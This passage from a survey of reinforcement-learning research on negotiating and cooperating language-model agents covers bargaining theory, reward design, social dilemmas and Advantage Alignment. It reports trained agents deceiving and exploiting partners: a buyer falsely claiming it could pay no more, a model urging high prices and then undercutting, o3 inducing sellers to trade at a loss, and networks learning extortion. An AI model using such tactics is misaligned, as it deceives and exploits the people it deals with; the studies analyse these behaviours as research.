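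Even for schedules and bills, the program can check a plan only because someone wrote both role cards. A real person in Maya's position would have no role card, so a company that wanted to train on live conversations would have to ask her afterwards or wait to see who turns up at the pitch.

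## Bargaining with hidden prices

Price negotiations are especially easy to check with a program because the key private fact on each side is a single number. From those two numbers and the agreed price, the program can calculate how much each side gained.

Economists call the two limits at the apple stall, $1.60 for the seller and $1.80 for the buyer, reservation prices, and the 20 cents between them the surplus. If s is the seller's reservation price, b the buyer's and p the agreed price, then

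seller's share = (p − s) / (b − s) and buyer's share = (b − p) / (b − s).

At $1.65, the seller gets a quarter of the surplus and the buyer gets the rest. An agent is individually rational if it never accepts a deal that leaves it worse off than no deal, so a seller who accepts $1.58 is not individually rational.

### Why some good trades fail

It is tempting to count every missed sale with a positive surplus as a mistake. But Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved that private information makes some of these failures unavoidable. Their theorem covers one buyer and one seller of a single item, under these conditions:

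- Each side knows its own reservation price, but only the probabilities of the other's.
- The two prices are independent, and each can fall anywhere in a continuous range. The ranges overlap, so that, as Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, puts it, gains from trade are uncertain.
- Neither side has to take part if it expects to lose by doing so.
- Nobody outside the trade subsidises it.
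- Each side does what is best for itself, given how the other behaves.

Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure leads to a trade every time the buyer's limit is above the seller's, because a buyer who would pay $1.80 gains by acting like one who would pay less, and a seller gains by acting like one who would demand more. To remove both incentives, a procedure would have to give each side the whole surplus. If the seller's limit were $1.60, the buyer would pay $1.60, the seller would receive $1.80, and somebody else would have to supply the 20-cent difference.

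The loss can be large. Suppose each limit is equally likely to be anywhere between $1 and $2. Both sides write down a price simultaneously, and if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that when limits are spread evenly like this, the game has an equilibrium that achieves the highest expected gains any procedure allows. Yet in that equilibrium, the two sides trade only if the buyer's limit is at least 25 cents above the seller's. A seller with a limit of $1.60 writes $1.65 and a buyer with a limit of $1.80 writes $1.62, so they miss a sale that would have benefited both. In total, 44 per cent of the worthwhile trades fail, but these are the least valuable ones, so only 16 per cent of the possible gains are lost.

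A trained agent that misses some worthwhile trades is therefore not necessarily a poor bargainer. The theorem also implies that if two agents completed every worthwhile trade, at least one of them could have earned more by holding out.

### Separating offers from talk

Even prices are hard to score in free conversation, because "I could see $1.70 working" may or may not be an offer. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues built a simulator in which only a formal command makes an offer binding (*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, 2026). Agents can also send messages, look up past prices, accept, reject or quit. The seller posts the first price, and the two sides have up to ten rounds to agree. In about 65 per cent of the scenarios, some price suits both sides, while in the rest at least one side would lose money on any deal.

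Five leading models of 2025 played 15,000 negotiations, and each model bought from and sold to every model. The table covers the scenarios where a good deal was possible, and the shares are averages over completed deals.

| Model | Share as buyer | Share as seller | Deals as buyer | Deals as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% | 98% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% | 97% | 92% |
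| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% | 94% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% | 94% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% | 86% | 95% |

Sellers usually did better than buyers, which Bergemann and colleagues attribute to sellers posting the first price. As a seller, OpenAI's o3 opened at three times its own limit, compared with about twice for the other models, and then made the fastest concessions. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and got the smallest share and the fewest deals. With these partners, firm opening offers prevented few sales.

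When no price could suit both sides, o3 as buyer still got weaker models to sell at a loss, GPT-4.1 in 11.5 per cent of negotiations and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5 per cent. In those deals the seller lost more than o3 gained.

### When reinforcement undoes imitation

Bergemann and colleagues then trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, in the same simulator. The models first imitated DeepSeek-R1 negotiating with itself. They were then trained with GRPO while negotiating with GPT-4.1, sometimes as buyer and sometimes as seller. The reward was the model's share of the surplus, plus up to 1.5 points for valid commands and consistent offers.

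The models bargained harder after imitation training. With GPT-4.1 as seller, the 8B buyer's share rose from 22.4 to 40.8 per cent, and its deal rate from 53.5 to 69.8 per cent. The 14B seller also took a larger share, but its deal rate fell from 97.3 to 49.3 per cent. Reinforcement learning reversed most of these changes. The 8B buyer's share fell back to 20.4 per cent. The 14B seller's deal rate rose to 99.0 per cent, and its share returned to 40.2 per cent, almost exactly its level before any training.

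The gains from imitation carried over to o3-mini, a partner that neither training stage had used. With o3-mini as seller, the 8B buyer's share rose from 11.2 to 36.1 per cent after imitation, then fell to 11.6 per cent after reinforcement learning. On the cheapest fifth of items, its share rose from 1.8 per cent before training to 31.5 per cent after imitation. The model had apparently learned to scale its offers to each item's value instead of memorising prices.

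Bergemann and colleagues attribute the reversal to the reward. An agent earns no reward for surplus if it walks away or makes a deal at a loss, but it may earn some from any other deal, so training favours making deals. Their evidence is strongest for the 8B seller in scenarios where no good deal existed. With o3-mini as buyer, the seller struck deals in 4.0 per cent of these scenarios before training, 0.25 per cent after imitation and 6.5 per cent after reinforcement learning.

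This explanation also fits the 14B seller's average surplus. After imitation, the seller's share was at most about 68 per cent in any price range, and it sold less than half the time, so it averaged no more than 34 per cent of the available surplus. It earned more by closing nearly every deal for 40 per cent. But the 8B buyer had averaged about 28 per cent, so its later share of 20.4 per cent would have earned it less even if it had closed every deal. The missing penalty cannot explain that. Perhaps learning to sell made the same model worse at buying, or the points for form outweighed the points for surplus.

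### A buyer trained with verifiable rewards

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, made bad deals costly. They trained Qwen3-30B to buy Amazon products from an untrained copy of itself, without an imitation stage. A program intercepted any reply in which the seller went below its cost, so the buyer could not profit from the seller's mistakes. If the two sides agreed on a price, the reward was

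R = (b − p) / |b − s|,

with values outside −1 to 1 cut off. A buyer with a limit of $1.80 who gets apples for $1.65 from the seller with a limit of $1.60 earns 0.75. No deal earns 0. If the buyer's limit is below the seller's, any price the seller accepts yields −1, and so does offering more than the budget or breaking the format.

Over 60 updates, each based on 512 conversations, Liu and colleagues observed four phases:

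1. **Greed (updates 0–12).** The buyer stopped opening close to its budget and made much lower first offers.
2. **Deadlock (12–20).** Its offers became so low that sellers refused them, and its deal rate reached its lowest point.
3. **Concession (20–30).** It raised its first offers slightly, and deals recovered.
4. **Persuasion (30–60).** First offers fell again, but this time about 90 per cent of negotiations still ended in a deal.

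One test item was a bottle of cologne with a list price of $70. The buyer could pay up to $56, and the seller's cost was $23.24. The untrained buyer opened at $50, then announced that $56 was its maximum and paid it. The trained buyer opened at $10, moved to $25 and got the cologne for $30 after falsely claiming that it could go no higher.

Liu and colleagues attribute the last phase to persuasive language. But the seller stayed the same throughout training, so the buyer may instead have learned which sequence of prices that seller accepts. They do not report a run in which the buyer could only name prices, which would separate the two explanations.

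On 128 products held out from training, the buyer closed 92.0 per cent of negotiations and took 83.9 per cent of the surplus in those deals. Before training, it closed 73.4 per cent and took 23.9 per cent of the surplus. GPT-5.4, with its reasoning set to high, closed 91.8 per cent as a buyer but took only 43.8 per cent of the surplus.

The harder test used GPT-5.4 as the seller, which the trained buyer had not encountered before. The buyer's average reward fell from 0.766 to 0.408, still more than twice the 0.182 that GPT-5.4 earned as a buyer in the same test. But the trained buyer's deal rate fell to 75.0 per cent, below GPT-5.4's 91.4 per cent.

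Liu and colleagues also instructed some sellers to beg, others to insult the buyer and others to refuse almost everything. The trained buyer earned 0.695 with the begging seller, 0.499 with the insulting seller and 0.117 with the stubborn one. GPT-5.4 earned 0.380 with the begging seller. The paper gives two different GPT-5.4 scores for each of the other sellers, 0.126 and 0.227 for the insulting one and −0.001 and 0.026 for the stubborn one. The trained buyer did better than GPT-5.4 with every seller, whichever scores are used.

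### One seller, several buyers

With several buyers, a seller also has to find out who can pay most. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same team, describes a seller trained to sell one item to one of three potential buyers. The seller can send seven messages in total and at most three to each buyer, so it cannot bargain fully with everyone. The buyers are copies of the trained buyer from the earlier study, and they cannot see one another's conversations. One has a budget of 40 to 55 per cent of the list price, another 65 to 80 per cent and the third 100 to 115 per cent, but all of them open at 25 to 30 per cent, so the seller can learn almost nothing about their budgets from the first offers.

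The reward is the seller's profit divided by the difference between list price and cost, capped at 1. It is 0 if there is no deal and −1 if the seller offers to sell below cost. For an apple seller with a cost of $1.60 and a list price of $2.00, a sale at $1.90 gives a reward of 0.75.

The seller, again based on Qwen3-30B, learned in three phases. In the first 12 updates, it stopped selling below cost, which it had done in about a quarter of negotiations. From then until update 30, it closed more deals, but at little profit and with whichever buyer was easiest. After that, its prices rose as the share of its deals made with the richest buyer climbed from 56 to 97 per cent.

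| Seller | Buyers | Reward | Deals | Deals made with the richest buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 3 | −0.151 | 35.5% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 3 | 0.123 | 68.0% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 3 | 0.580 | 82.8% | 99.5% |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 5 | 0.400 | 95.1% | 46.5% |
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 5 | 0.540 | 70.7% | 70.7% |

GPT-5.1 wrote to an average of 2.94 of the three buyers, compared with 2.47 for the trained seller, but usually sold to the wrong one. The trained seller was better at holding the list price and watching which buyers raised their offers towards it.

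A seller can create more value by choosing the buyer who values the item most. Suppose the apple seller has one crate left, and a second customer would pay up to $2.10 a pound. Selling to the first customer creates 20 cents of surplus a pound, and selling to the second creates 50, whatever the price. In the three-buyer test, the trained seller sold more often and matched the item to the buyer who valued it most.

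In the test with five buyers, each buyer had a random budget between 40 and 115 per cent of the list price and chose their own opening offer, and the seller had nine messages. The trained seller still earned the most, but it failed to sell in 29 per cent of cases. In training, one buyer could always pay the list price, whereas with five random budgets there is a 33 per cent chance that nobody can (0.8⁵). A seller that has learned to wait for a buyer who can pay the list price would lose sales in those markets, but the published results don't show whether the failures occurred there.

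### GameTalk: hidden intentions as well as prices

The private information can be something other than a price. *GameTalk* (Conchello Vendrell, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) trained a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters to play three games through conversation with an untrained copy of itself. The trainer makes eight copies of a partial conversation at one of the policy's turns, and the policy writes a different reply in each. All eight conversations continue to the end, as REFUEL's two versions do, and GRPO or DPO uses the final results to update the policy's replies at the branching point. A third method, STaR, trains the policy to imitate all its turns in the most successful conversations.

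The reward combines the result of the game with a small bonus for natural language and a much larger one for leverage, which is the best average result the policy could get given what the partner is about to do:

LO = max over π of E[u(a, a′)],

where u is the payoff, a is the policy's move under strategy π and a′ is the partner's likely move. In rock-paper-scissors, with 2 points for a win and 1 for a draw, a partner who picks at random leaves the policy an average of 1 point. If the conversation makes the partner choose rock 70 per cent of the time and the other moves 15 per cent each, playing paper averages 1.55. To calculate this, the trainer asks the partner model for its move probabilities, which are hidden from the policy.

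Conchello Vendrell and colleagues first tested the leverage bonus in a version of rock-paper-scissors where the policy could not play paper and its partner did not know this. The untrained model won 17.3 per cent of games. Training on game results alone raised this to 41.7 per cent, and adding the leverage bonus raised it to 56.1 per cent. A bonus for correctly predicting the partner's move improved predictions, but the model won only 21.2 per cent of games.

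| Training | Rock-paper-scissors: games won | Bertrand competition: earnings | Bargaining: power |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | −0.12 | 0.38 |
| GRPO | 73.4% | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| DPO | 70.8% | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| STaR | 51.1% | −0.05 | 0.34 |

In Bertrand competition, two firms set prices over five rounds, and the cheaper one makes all the sales. Earnings are scaled so that a monopolist's profit is 1, and two firms that both charge the monopoly price get 0.5 each. The DPO model earned 0.44 by recommending high prices and then undercutting them, although the score alone looks like near-perfect cooperation. On a scale where 0 means equal earnings, the model went from −0.73 to 1.00, so its rival got very little. Honest coordination would not have created much value either, since high prices come at the customers' expense.

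In the bargaining game, the policy plays a shop that buys stock from a wholesaler, and the two negotiate both quantity and price. A bargaining power of 0.5 means a balanced deal, and 1 means the buyer takes everything. The untrained buyer lost an average of $334 by accepting deals that were worse than no deal, while the DPO buyer gained $329. About half of that improvement came from avoiding those losses.

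In this game, the total surplus depends on the quantity traded. If the shop values its first unit at $12, its second at $6 and its third at $4, and each costs $3 to make, trading three units creates $13 of surplus, while trading one creates $9. The main results do not include the total surplus, so they do not show whether the trained buyer found better quantities or only pushed down the price.

### New value or the partner's money

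All four studies reward the trained agent's own gain, but they treat failure differently:

| Study | Reward for a good deal | No deal | Deal at a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergemann and colleagues | Share of the surplus | 0 | 0 |
| Liu and colleagues, buyer | Share of the surplus | 0 | −1 |
| Liu and colleagues, several buyers | Profit relative to the list price | 0 | −1 |
| GameTalk, bargaining | Money gained | 0 | Money lost |

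Unlike Bergemann and colleagues' reward, the second and third rewards train an agent to refuse bad deals. None of the four rewards counts the partner's gain. An agent can gain by claiming a larger share of the same surplus, which takes money from the partner, or by closing a deal that would otherwise have failed, which creates new value.

Multiplying the deal rate by the agent's share gives the agent's average share of the possible surplus. The partner gets the rest of the surplus from completed deals. These figures are approximate because the calculation treats every negotiation as equally valuable.

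| Buyer | Seller | Buyer's part | Seller's part | Lost through failed deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | GPT-4.1 | 12% | 42% | 47% |
| Qwen3-8B after imitation | GPT-4.1 | 28% | 41% | 30% |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | Qwen3-30B | 18% | 56% | 27% |
| Qwen3-30B, trained | Qwen3-30B | 77% | 15% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-30B | 40% | 52% | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B, trained | GPT-5.4 | 41% | 34% | 25% |
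| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | 18% | 73% | 9% |

The 8B buyer's gain from imitation came almost entirely from new value, since the GPT-4.1 seller earned as much as before. Reinforcement learning raised the 30B buyer's earnings by about 60 points, of which roughly 19 came from additional deals and 41 from the seller. With the same seller, the 30B buyer earned more than GPT-5.4 did as buyer, and the entire difference came from the seller's earnings. When GPT-5.4 was the seller, the 30B buyer earned 23 points more than the GPT-5.4 buyer, but the seller earned 39 points less, so their combined earnings were 16 points lower.

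Holding out in this way is rational for the buyer, and this behaviour makes perfect efficiency impossible in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem. But none of the studies calculates the best achievable result for its own range of prices, so it is unclear how many of the failures were unavoidable because of private information.

A trainer who wanted more new value could reward the sum of both gains, but the agreed price would not affect that reward, because moving a cent from one side to the other leaves the sum unchanged. The product of the two gains, which Kang and colleagues used to measure deals between campers, favours both reaching a deal and splitting the gains evenly. At the apple stall, the product is 10 × 10 = 100 at a price of $1.70, 18 × 2 = 36 at $1.78, and zero if the seller and buyer walk away.

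## What training does to cooperation

In the price negotiations, neither the buyer nor the seller could go back on a deal once they had settled on $1.70. People also use "cooperation" for less secure arrangements, and the word covers at least three kinds of behaviour that training may affect differently.

Two sides agree when they accept an arrangement that leaves both better off than walking away. For example, a seller whose minimum price is $1.60 gains by selling at $1.70. An agent compromises when it accepts less than it could have had. The seller compromises by accepting $1.70 if she knows the buyer would have paid $1.78. Agents sustain cooperation when they keep to an arrangement even though they would gain more by breaking it. The seller does this if she delivers good apples after agreeing on $1.70, when she could have gained more by hiding bruised ones at the bottom of the crate.

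### When defection pays

Suppose the seller hands over a closed crate and the buyer a sealed envelope, so neither can check what they received until after they part. The table gives the seller's points first and the buyer's second.

| | Buyer pays in full | Buyer pays short |
|---|---|---|
| Seller packs good apples | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Seller packs bruised apples | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

By packing bruised apples, the seller earns 5 points instead of 3 if the buyer pays in full, and 1 instead of 0 if the buyer pays short. The buyer likewise earns more by paying short, whatever the seller does. If both reason this way, each gets 1 point instead of the 3 they would have earned by cooperating. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known social dilemma. In a social dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff but raises the others' payoff by much more.

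In *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), six language models played four social dilemmas once each and were told to maximise their own points. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash defected nearly every time. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated often, about half the time in three of the games.

The reasoning changes if the buyer and seller expect to trade again. Suppose each cooperates until the other cheats and then never cooperates again. Cheating gains 2 points now and loses 2 in every later round. If δ is the probability of another round, cooperating pays at least as well when

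3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ / (1 − δ),

which means δ ≥ 0.5. But two traders who always cheat each other are also in a stable situation, because neither gains by being the only one to cooperate. Repetition therefore makes cooperation possible, and training can still end in either outcome.

### OMAR: compromise that the judge rewards

In OMAR, one model plays both characters in a SOTOPIA scenario, and each character receives its own reward. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-5 score the trained model on five skills that were not in the reward, including seeking compromise and seeking mutual benefit. These scores rose more than the scores used in training, with an especially large gain for compromise. In one scenario, Sophia wants $2.00 a pound for her apples and Mia wants to pay $1.50. The trained model offered $1.80 for a bulk order, with delivery included. In another, one character wants fried chicken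 and the other wants to eat healthily. The model proposed chicken tonight and promised a salad bar tomorrow.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that collaboration can emerge from training on opposed goals. But they note that when the model looks for partial solutions, the judge "would give higher partial scores", which would give even a purely selfish agent a reason to compromise. Suppose an agent that holds out for the full price of $2.00 has a 40 per cent chance of a goal score of 10 and otherwise gets 1, for an average of 4.6, while settling at $1.80 gets 6 for certain. Training would then favour settling. If the judge instead gave 10 for the full price and 0 for anything less, holding out would average 4 and settling would get 0, so the same training would favour holding out.

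Two other features of OMAR also favor compromise. The reward includes the relationship score, which a friendly compromise tends to raise. And because the model plays both sides, a policy that never gives way is paired with an equally stubborn partner.

The test also overlaps with the reward, since the judge's definition of compromise is a willingness to find middle ground "for partial goal achievement". The results show that the model learned to propose compromises, but not that it would propose ones that left it worse off. A run with an all-or-nothing goal score and no reward for the relationship would help to distinguish these, but Jiang and colleagues do not report one. Their Werewolf players also supported teammates while deceiving everyone else, but teammates win or lose together, so this cooperation required no sacrifice.

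OMAR's results provide even less evidence about whether the model keeps promises. The conversation ends before anyone goes to the salad bar, so the model earns the same reward whether or not it would have gone.

### Ordinary reinforcement learning leads to greed

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained models in situations where they could break faith and the partner could respond. Their three games each last ten rounds:

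- **Iterated prisoner's dilemma.** The payoffs are those of the apple crate. The prompt calls the moves A and B and never names the game, which makes it harder for a model to recall a textbook answer.
- **Split No-Comm.** Two agents divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 points to each agent, and both agents know all the values.
- **Trust-and-Split.** Two agents divide ten coins. Each has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and a coin is worth 10 points to the agent with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each agent sends one message, then both state at the same time how many coins they want. They see each other's hands and claims before the next round.

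If the claims in Trust-and-Split add up to more than ten, the agents get coins in proportion to what they asked for. When both ask for all ten, each gets five, worth 50 points to the agent with the winning hand and 5 to the other. If the agent with the losing hand asks for none, its partner gets 100 points. Since each agent has the winning hand half the time, both average 27.5 points a round if they always ask for all ten, and 50 if the one with the losing hand always yields. But in any single round, the agent with the losing hand gains 5 points by asking for all ten instead of yielding, and its partner loses 50.

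Piche and colleagues first used a version of GRPO to train Qwen, Llama and Gemma models in self-play, rewarding each agent for its own points. All the models ended up playing greedily in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model started with a payoff above that of constant defection and drifted down to it. The other two games give weaker evidence that training removed cooperative habits, because the Qwen models improved at first and then collapsed, and the Llama and Gemma models started with low scores and went straight to greedy play.

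In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents told each other the truth about their hands and then claimed every coin. Sharing private information was therefore not enough to make them cooperate.

A simple remedy is to reward each agent for the sum of both agents' points. Agents trained this way averaged 49.9 points in Trust-and-Split, almost the maximum, when they played each other. But they also cooperated with a greedy agent, and earned only 17.5 while it earned 50.6.

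### Advantage Alignment

Piche and colleagues wanted agents that cooperate only with partners who do the same. They adapted Advantage Alignment, an algorithm that three of them had helped to develop for small neural networks. It replaces an agent's usual advantage in round t with

A¹ₜ + βγ A²ₜ Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ,

where A¹ₜ is the agent's own advantage in that round and A²ₜ is the partner's. The sum runs over all earlier rounds k and gives the most weight to recent ones. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, and β sets the strength of the added term. Training repeats five steps:

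1. **Play.** The policy plays a group of games that start from the same random seed, so the hands or item values are the same in each. With a probability of one half, the partner in a game is an earlier version of the policy.
2. **Compare.** For each round, the trainer adds up a player's discounted points from then on and subtracts the average for the same player in the other games of the group. This gives the advantages of both players.
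3. **Look back.** The trainer adds up the agent's advantages from earlier rounds. A positive total means that the game has recently gone well for the agent.
4. **Align.** The trainer multiplies this total by the partner's current advantage and adds the result, scaled by βγ, to the agent's own advantage.
5. **Update.** The words the agent wrote in that round become more or less probable according to the combined number.

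Suppose β is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, the values for the prisoner's dilemma. The agent can now cooperate, which has an advantage of −1 for itself and +2 for its partner, or defect, which has +1 for itself and −2 for its partner. There has been one earlier round, and the agent's advantage in it was either +2 or −2. The added term is then 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 × 1.8 = 1.62, with a plus or minus sign:

| Earlier round | Cooperate now | Defect now |
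|---|---|---|
| Went well (+2) | −1 + 1.62 = +0.62 | 1 − 1.62 = −0.62 |
| Went badly (−2) | −1 − 1.62 = −2.62 | 1 + 1.62 = +2.62 |

Ordinary training would use −1 for cooperating and +1 for defecting in both rows, so it would always favour defection. With the added term, the agent learns to cooperate after good treatment and defect after bad treatment. This resembles tit-for-tat, the strategy of starting with cooperation and then copying the partner's last move.

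The derivation assumes that the partner more often chooses actions that bring it high rewards. If the agent is generous after a round that went well, it increases the partner's reward for what it did in that round, which gives the partner a reason to do it again. The ordinary advantage leaves out this effect on the partner's learning.

The trainer needs both agents' rewards to calculate the added term. Once trained, the policy acts only on its own private information and the dialogue history.

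### Cooperation without being exploited

The table shows average points per round for Qwen2.5-7B trained with Advantage Alignment, and for greedy and cooperative agents. In Split No-Comm, the greedy and cooperative agents follow fixed rules. In Trust-and-Split, the greedy agent is the model trained on its own points, and the cooperative agent is the model trained on the sum of both players' points.

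| Agent and partner | Split No-Comm (agent–partner) | Trust-and-Split (agent–partner) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy with greedy | 82.5–82.5 | 27.5–27.5 |
| Cooperative with greedy | 68.3–141.7 | 17.5–50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 109.8–109.8 | 41.6–41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with cooperative | 134.0–102.7 | 44.9–37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment with greedy | 82.0–86.5 | 26.2–30.0 |

The new agents earned almost as much with greedy partners as a greedy agent would have. In the prisoner's dilemma, they lost only the first round to a partner that always defected. They took more than their share when playing with partners that always cooperated, so the training taught them to reciprocate but not to be generous.

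The averages combine successful and failed runs. Two of the eight training runs in Trust-and-Split ended in greedy play. If those two scored 27.5 in self-play, the other six averaged about 46 out of a possible 50.

Piche and colleagues also tested whether a new agent could learn to exploit a frozen one. When the frozen agent was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort, the new agent began to exploit it after about 50 training steps, and the gap between their scores kept widening. When the frozen agent had been trained with Advantage Alignment, the new agent learned to cooperate, because cooperation gave it the highest score. This second result is better evidence of the Advantage Alignment agent's robustness than its scores with greedy agents, since training rewarded the new agent for exploiting any weakness it found, though a different learning method might still find one.

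They then removed parts of the method, with three training runs for each version. The scores are averages per round.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No earlier versions as partners | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No groups with the same seed | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| No added term (β = 0) | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

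Only the added term was necessary in all three games. Grouping by seed mattered most in Trust-and-Split, where an agent's points depend heavily on the hands it gets.

The method may not transfer easily to other models. When Piche and colleagues trained Olmo3 7B in Trust-and-Split with the settings they had used for Qwen, all three runs broke down and the model produced malformed text. A prompt telling the untrained Qwen to play tit-for-tat produced robust cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the other two games.

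### Partners that the agent has to work out

Google researchers found that agents can also learn to cooperate when training varies their partners and leaves the reward unchanged. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small recurrent networks that saw only moves and points. The networks used no language, although VentureBeat described the method as training a language-model agent against a mixed pool of opponents.

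The networks played the prisoner's dilemma in games of 100 rounds. In each round, both players got 1 point if they cooperated and 0 if they defected, while a lone defector got 2 and its partner lost 1. In half of the games, the partner was another learning network. In the other half, the partner cooperated with fixed probabilities, drawn at random, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The networks were not told which kind of partner they had.

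The networks learned to cooperate with each other under two different learning algorithms. They ended up in mutual defection when Weis and colleagues either removed the fixed-rule partners or kept them but told the networks at the start whom they were playing. Cooperation therefore depended on the networks both having a varied pool of partners and having to work out from the history what kind of partner they had.

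Weis and colleagues explain this in three stages and tested each one separately. First, a network that plays with many kinds of partners learns to adapt during the game, for example by exploiting a partner that always cooperates.

Another learner can exploit this flexibility. Suppose the learner responds to cooperation by cooperating 70 per cent of the time, and to defection by always defecting. A partner that always cooperates then averages 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4 points a round, while one that always defects soon gets 0. An adaptive partner therefore cooperates, and the learner averages 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3 points. Game theorists call this strategy extortion. In the experiment, new networks learned to extort a frozen adaptive one.

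Finally, when two extorting networks meet, each gives the other an incentive to cooperate more. Both adapt during the game by cooperating more, and training then reinforces this change.

An agent that adapts within a conversation gives its partner a reason to behave well. For example, a buyer might as well underpay a seller who will pack the same apples whatever he does, but if she responds to what he did last time, paying in full can earn him better apples. Her response depends on the history, so an agent that drops old turns to save computation may also lose its record of who kept their word.

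The last stage was less reliable with one of the two algorithms. Its extorting networks moved towards cooperation at first, but some runs later returned to mutual defection. Alexander Meulemans, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat that developers could reproduce the effect in language models with GRPO by varying the partners' prompts, training or policies, but the paper does not test this. In the experiments by Piche and colleagues, playing with earlier versions of the same policy did not prevent greed when β was 0, so earlier versions may not be varied enough.

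In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained language models that influenced how their partners learned in repeated games. The models steered their partners towards mutual benefit in some games and towards being exploited in others.

### One word before the hunt

Communication can increase cooperation without any training. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025), four different untrained models played a stag hunt. If all four hunt the stag, each gets 10 points. If anyone hunts a hare instead, the hare hunters get 3 and the stag hunters get nothing. Without communication, the cooperation rate was 0 per cent. When each model could first send the group one non-binding word, the rate rose to 48.3 per cent. The most common word in cooperative rounds was "stag".

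Since nobody trained these models for the game, the increase came from the messages. But cooperation is easier in a stag hunt than in a social dilemma, because a player who expects the other three to hunt the stag earns 10 by joining them and 3 by defecting, so it has no reason to break its word. The players only need assurance that the others will cooperate, and messages can give them some. Messages made little difference when the group consisted of two pairs of models from the same families, where cooperation was 52.2 per cent without messages and 50.0 per cent with them.

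Madmoun and Lahlou also tested messages in a game where each of four players can put tokens into a shared pot. The game multiplies the pot and divides it equally, and players can then spend tokens to punish others.

| Pot multiplied by | Return to a player on each token paid in | Contributions without and with messages | Average payoff without and with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.4 | 48% → 71% | 184.4 → 127.5 |
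| 4.0 | 1.0 | 55% → 100% | 457.9 → 480.0 |

At the lower multiplier, a player loses 0.6 tokens on every token it contributes, so it gains by promising to contribute and then holding back. Messages increased contributions but left the players poorer, which Madmoun and Lahlou attribute to exploitation and punishment of those who signalled cooperation. At the higher multiplier, a player loses nothing by contributing, so the messages did not have to overcome an incentive to hold back.

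This also helps to explain why ordinary reinforcement learning made the agents in Trust-and-Split greedy, even though they could send messages throughout training. They became greedy because honest messages did not remove the gain from claiming every coin.

Experience can make cooperation worse. In a further test, models first played shorter games, and Claude Opus 4.1 wrote strategic lessons from the results for them to read before the game with the lower multiplier. One lesson was that players in very short games should defect from the first round. The models' average payoff was 153.6 with these lessons, 211.7 with no earlier games, and 251.1 with bland advice in place of the lessons. The models applied a conclusion from short games to a longer one, where cooperation could have raised their payoffs. Because the lessons were only text in the prompt, the test does not show what updating the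 models' weights would do.

### Making promises hold

Changing the rules of the interaction can remove the temptation to defect when talk alone does not. At the apple stall, suppose both sides sign a contract under which anyone who cheats gives the other 3 points. Cooperating is then the better choice whatever the other side does. Cheating an honest partner earns 5 − 3 = 2, less than the 3 for cooperating. Being honest with a cheat earns 0 + 3 = 3, while cheating a cheat still earns 1 because the two transfers cancel.

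Tewolde and colleagues compared such contracts with other arrangements. In one, the same players met repeatedly, with an 80 per cent chance of another round. In another, players changed partners every round but could see how each new partner had behaved. In a third, players could let a mediator choose their move by a public rule, such as cooperating only if everyone else uses the mediator. The models themselves proposed and voted on the contracts and mediators.

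The table gives average payoffs over the four dilemmas, on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earn more become more common.

| Arrangement | Equal mix of six models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Same partner repeatedly | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners, with their own record | 0.32 | – |
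| New partners, with their past partners' records too | 0.23 | – |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Selection for higher earnings removed the little cooperation there was in single games, but made cooperation almost universal when agents had repeated partners, mediators or contracts. The simulation only changes how common six fixed models are, so it does not prove that reinforcement learning would have the same effect. But it suggests that pressure to earn more need not destroy cooperation if the rules reward it.

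Repetition worked much better with the same partner than with a series of new ones, even though the models could see the new partners' records. Giving the models more information about those partners' past made the results slightly worse. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models may have trouble using a long history.

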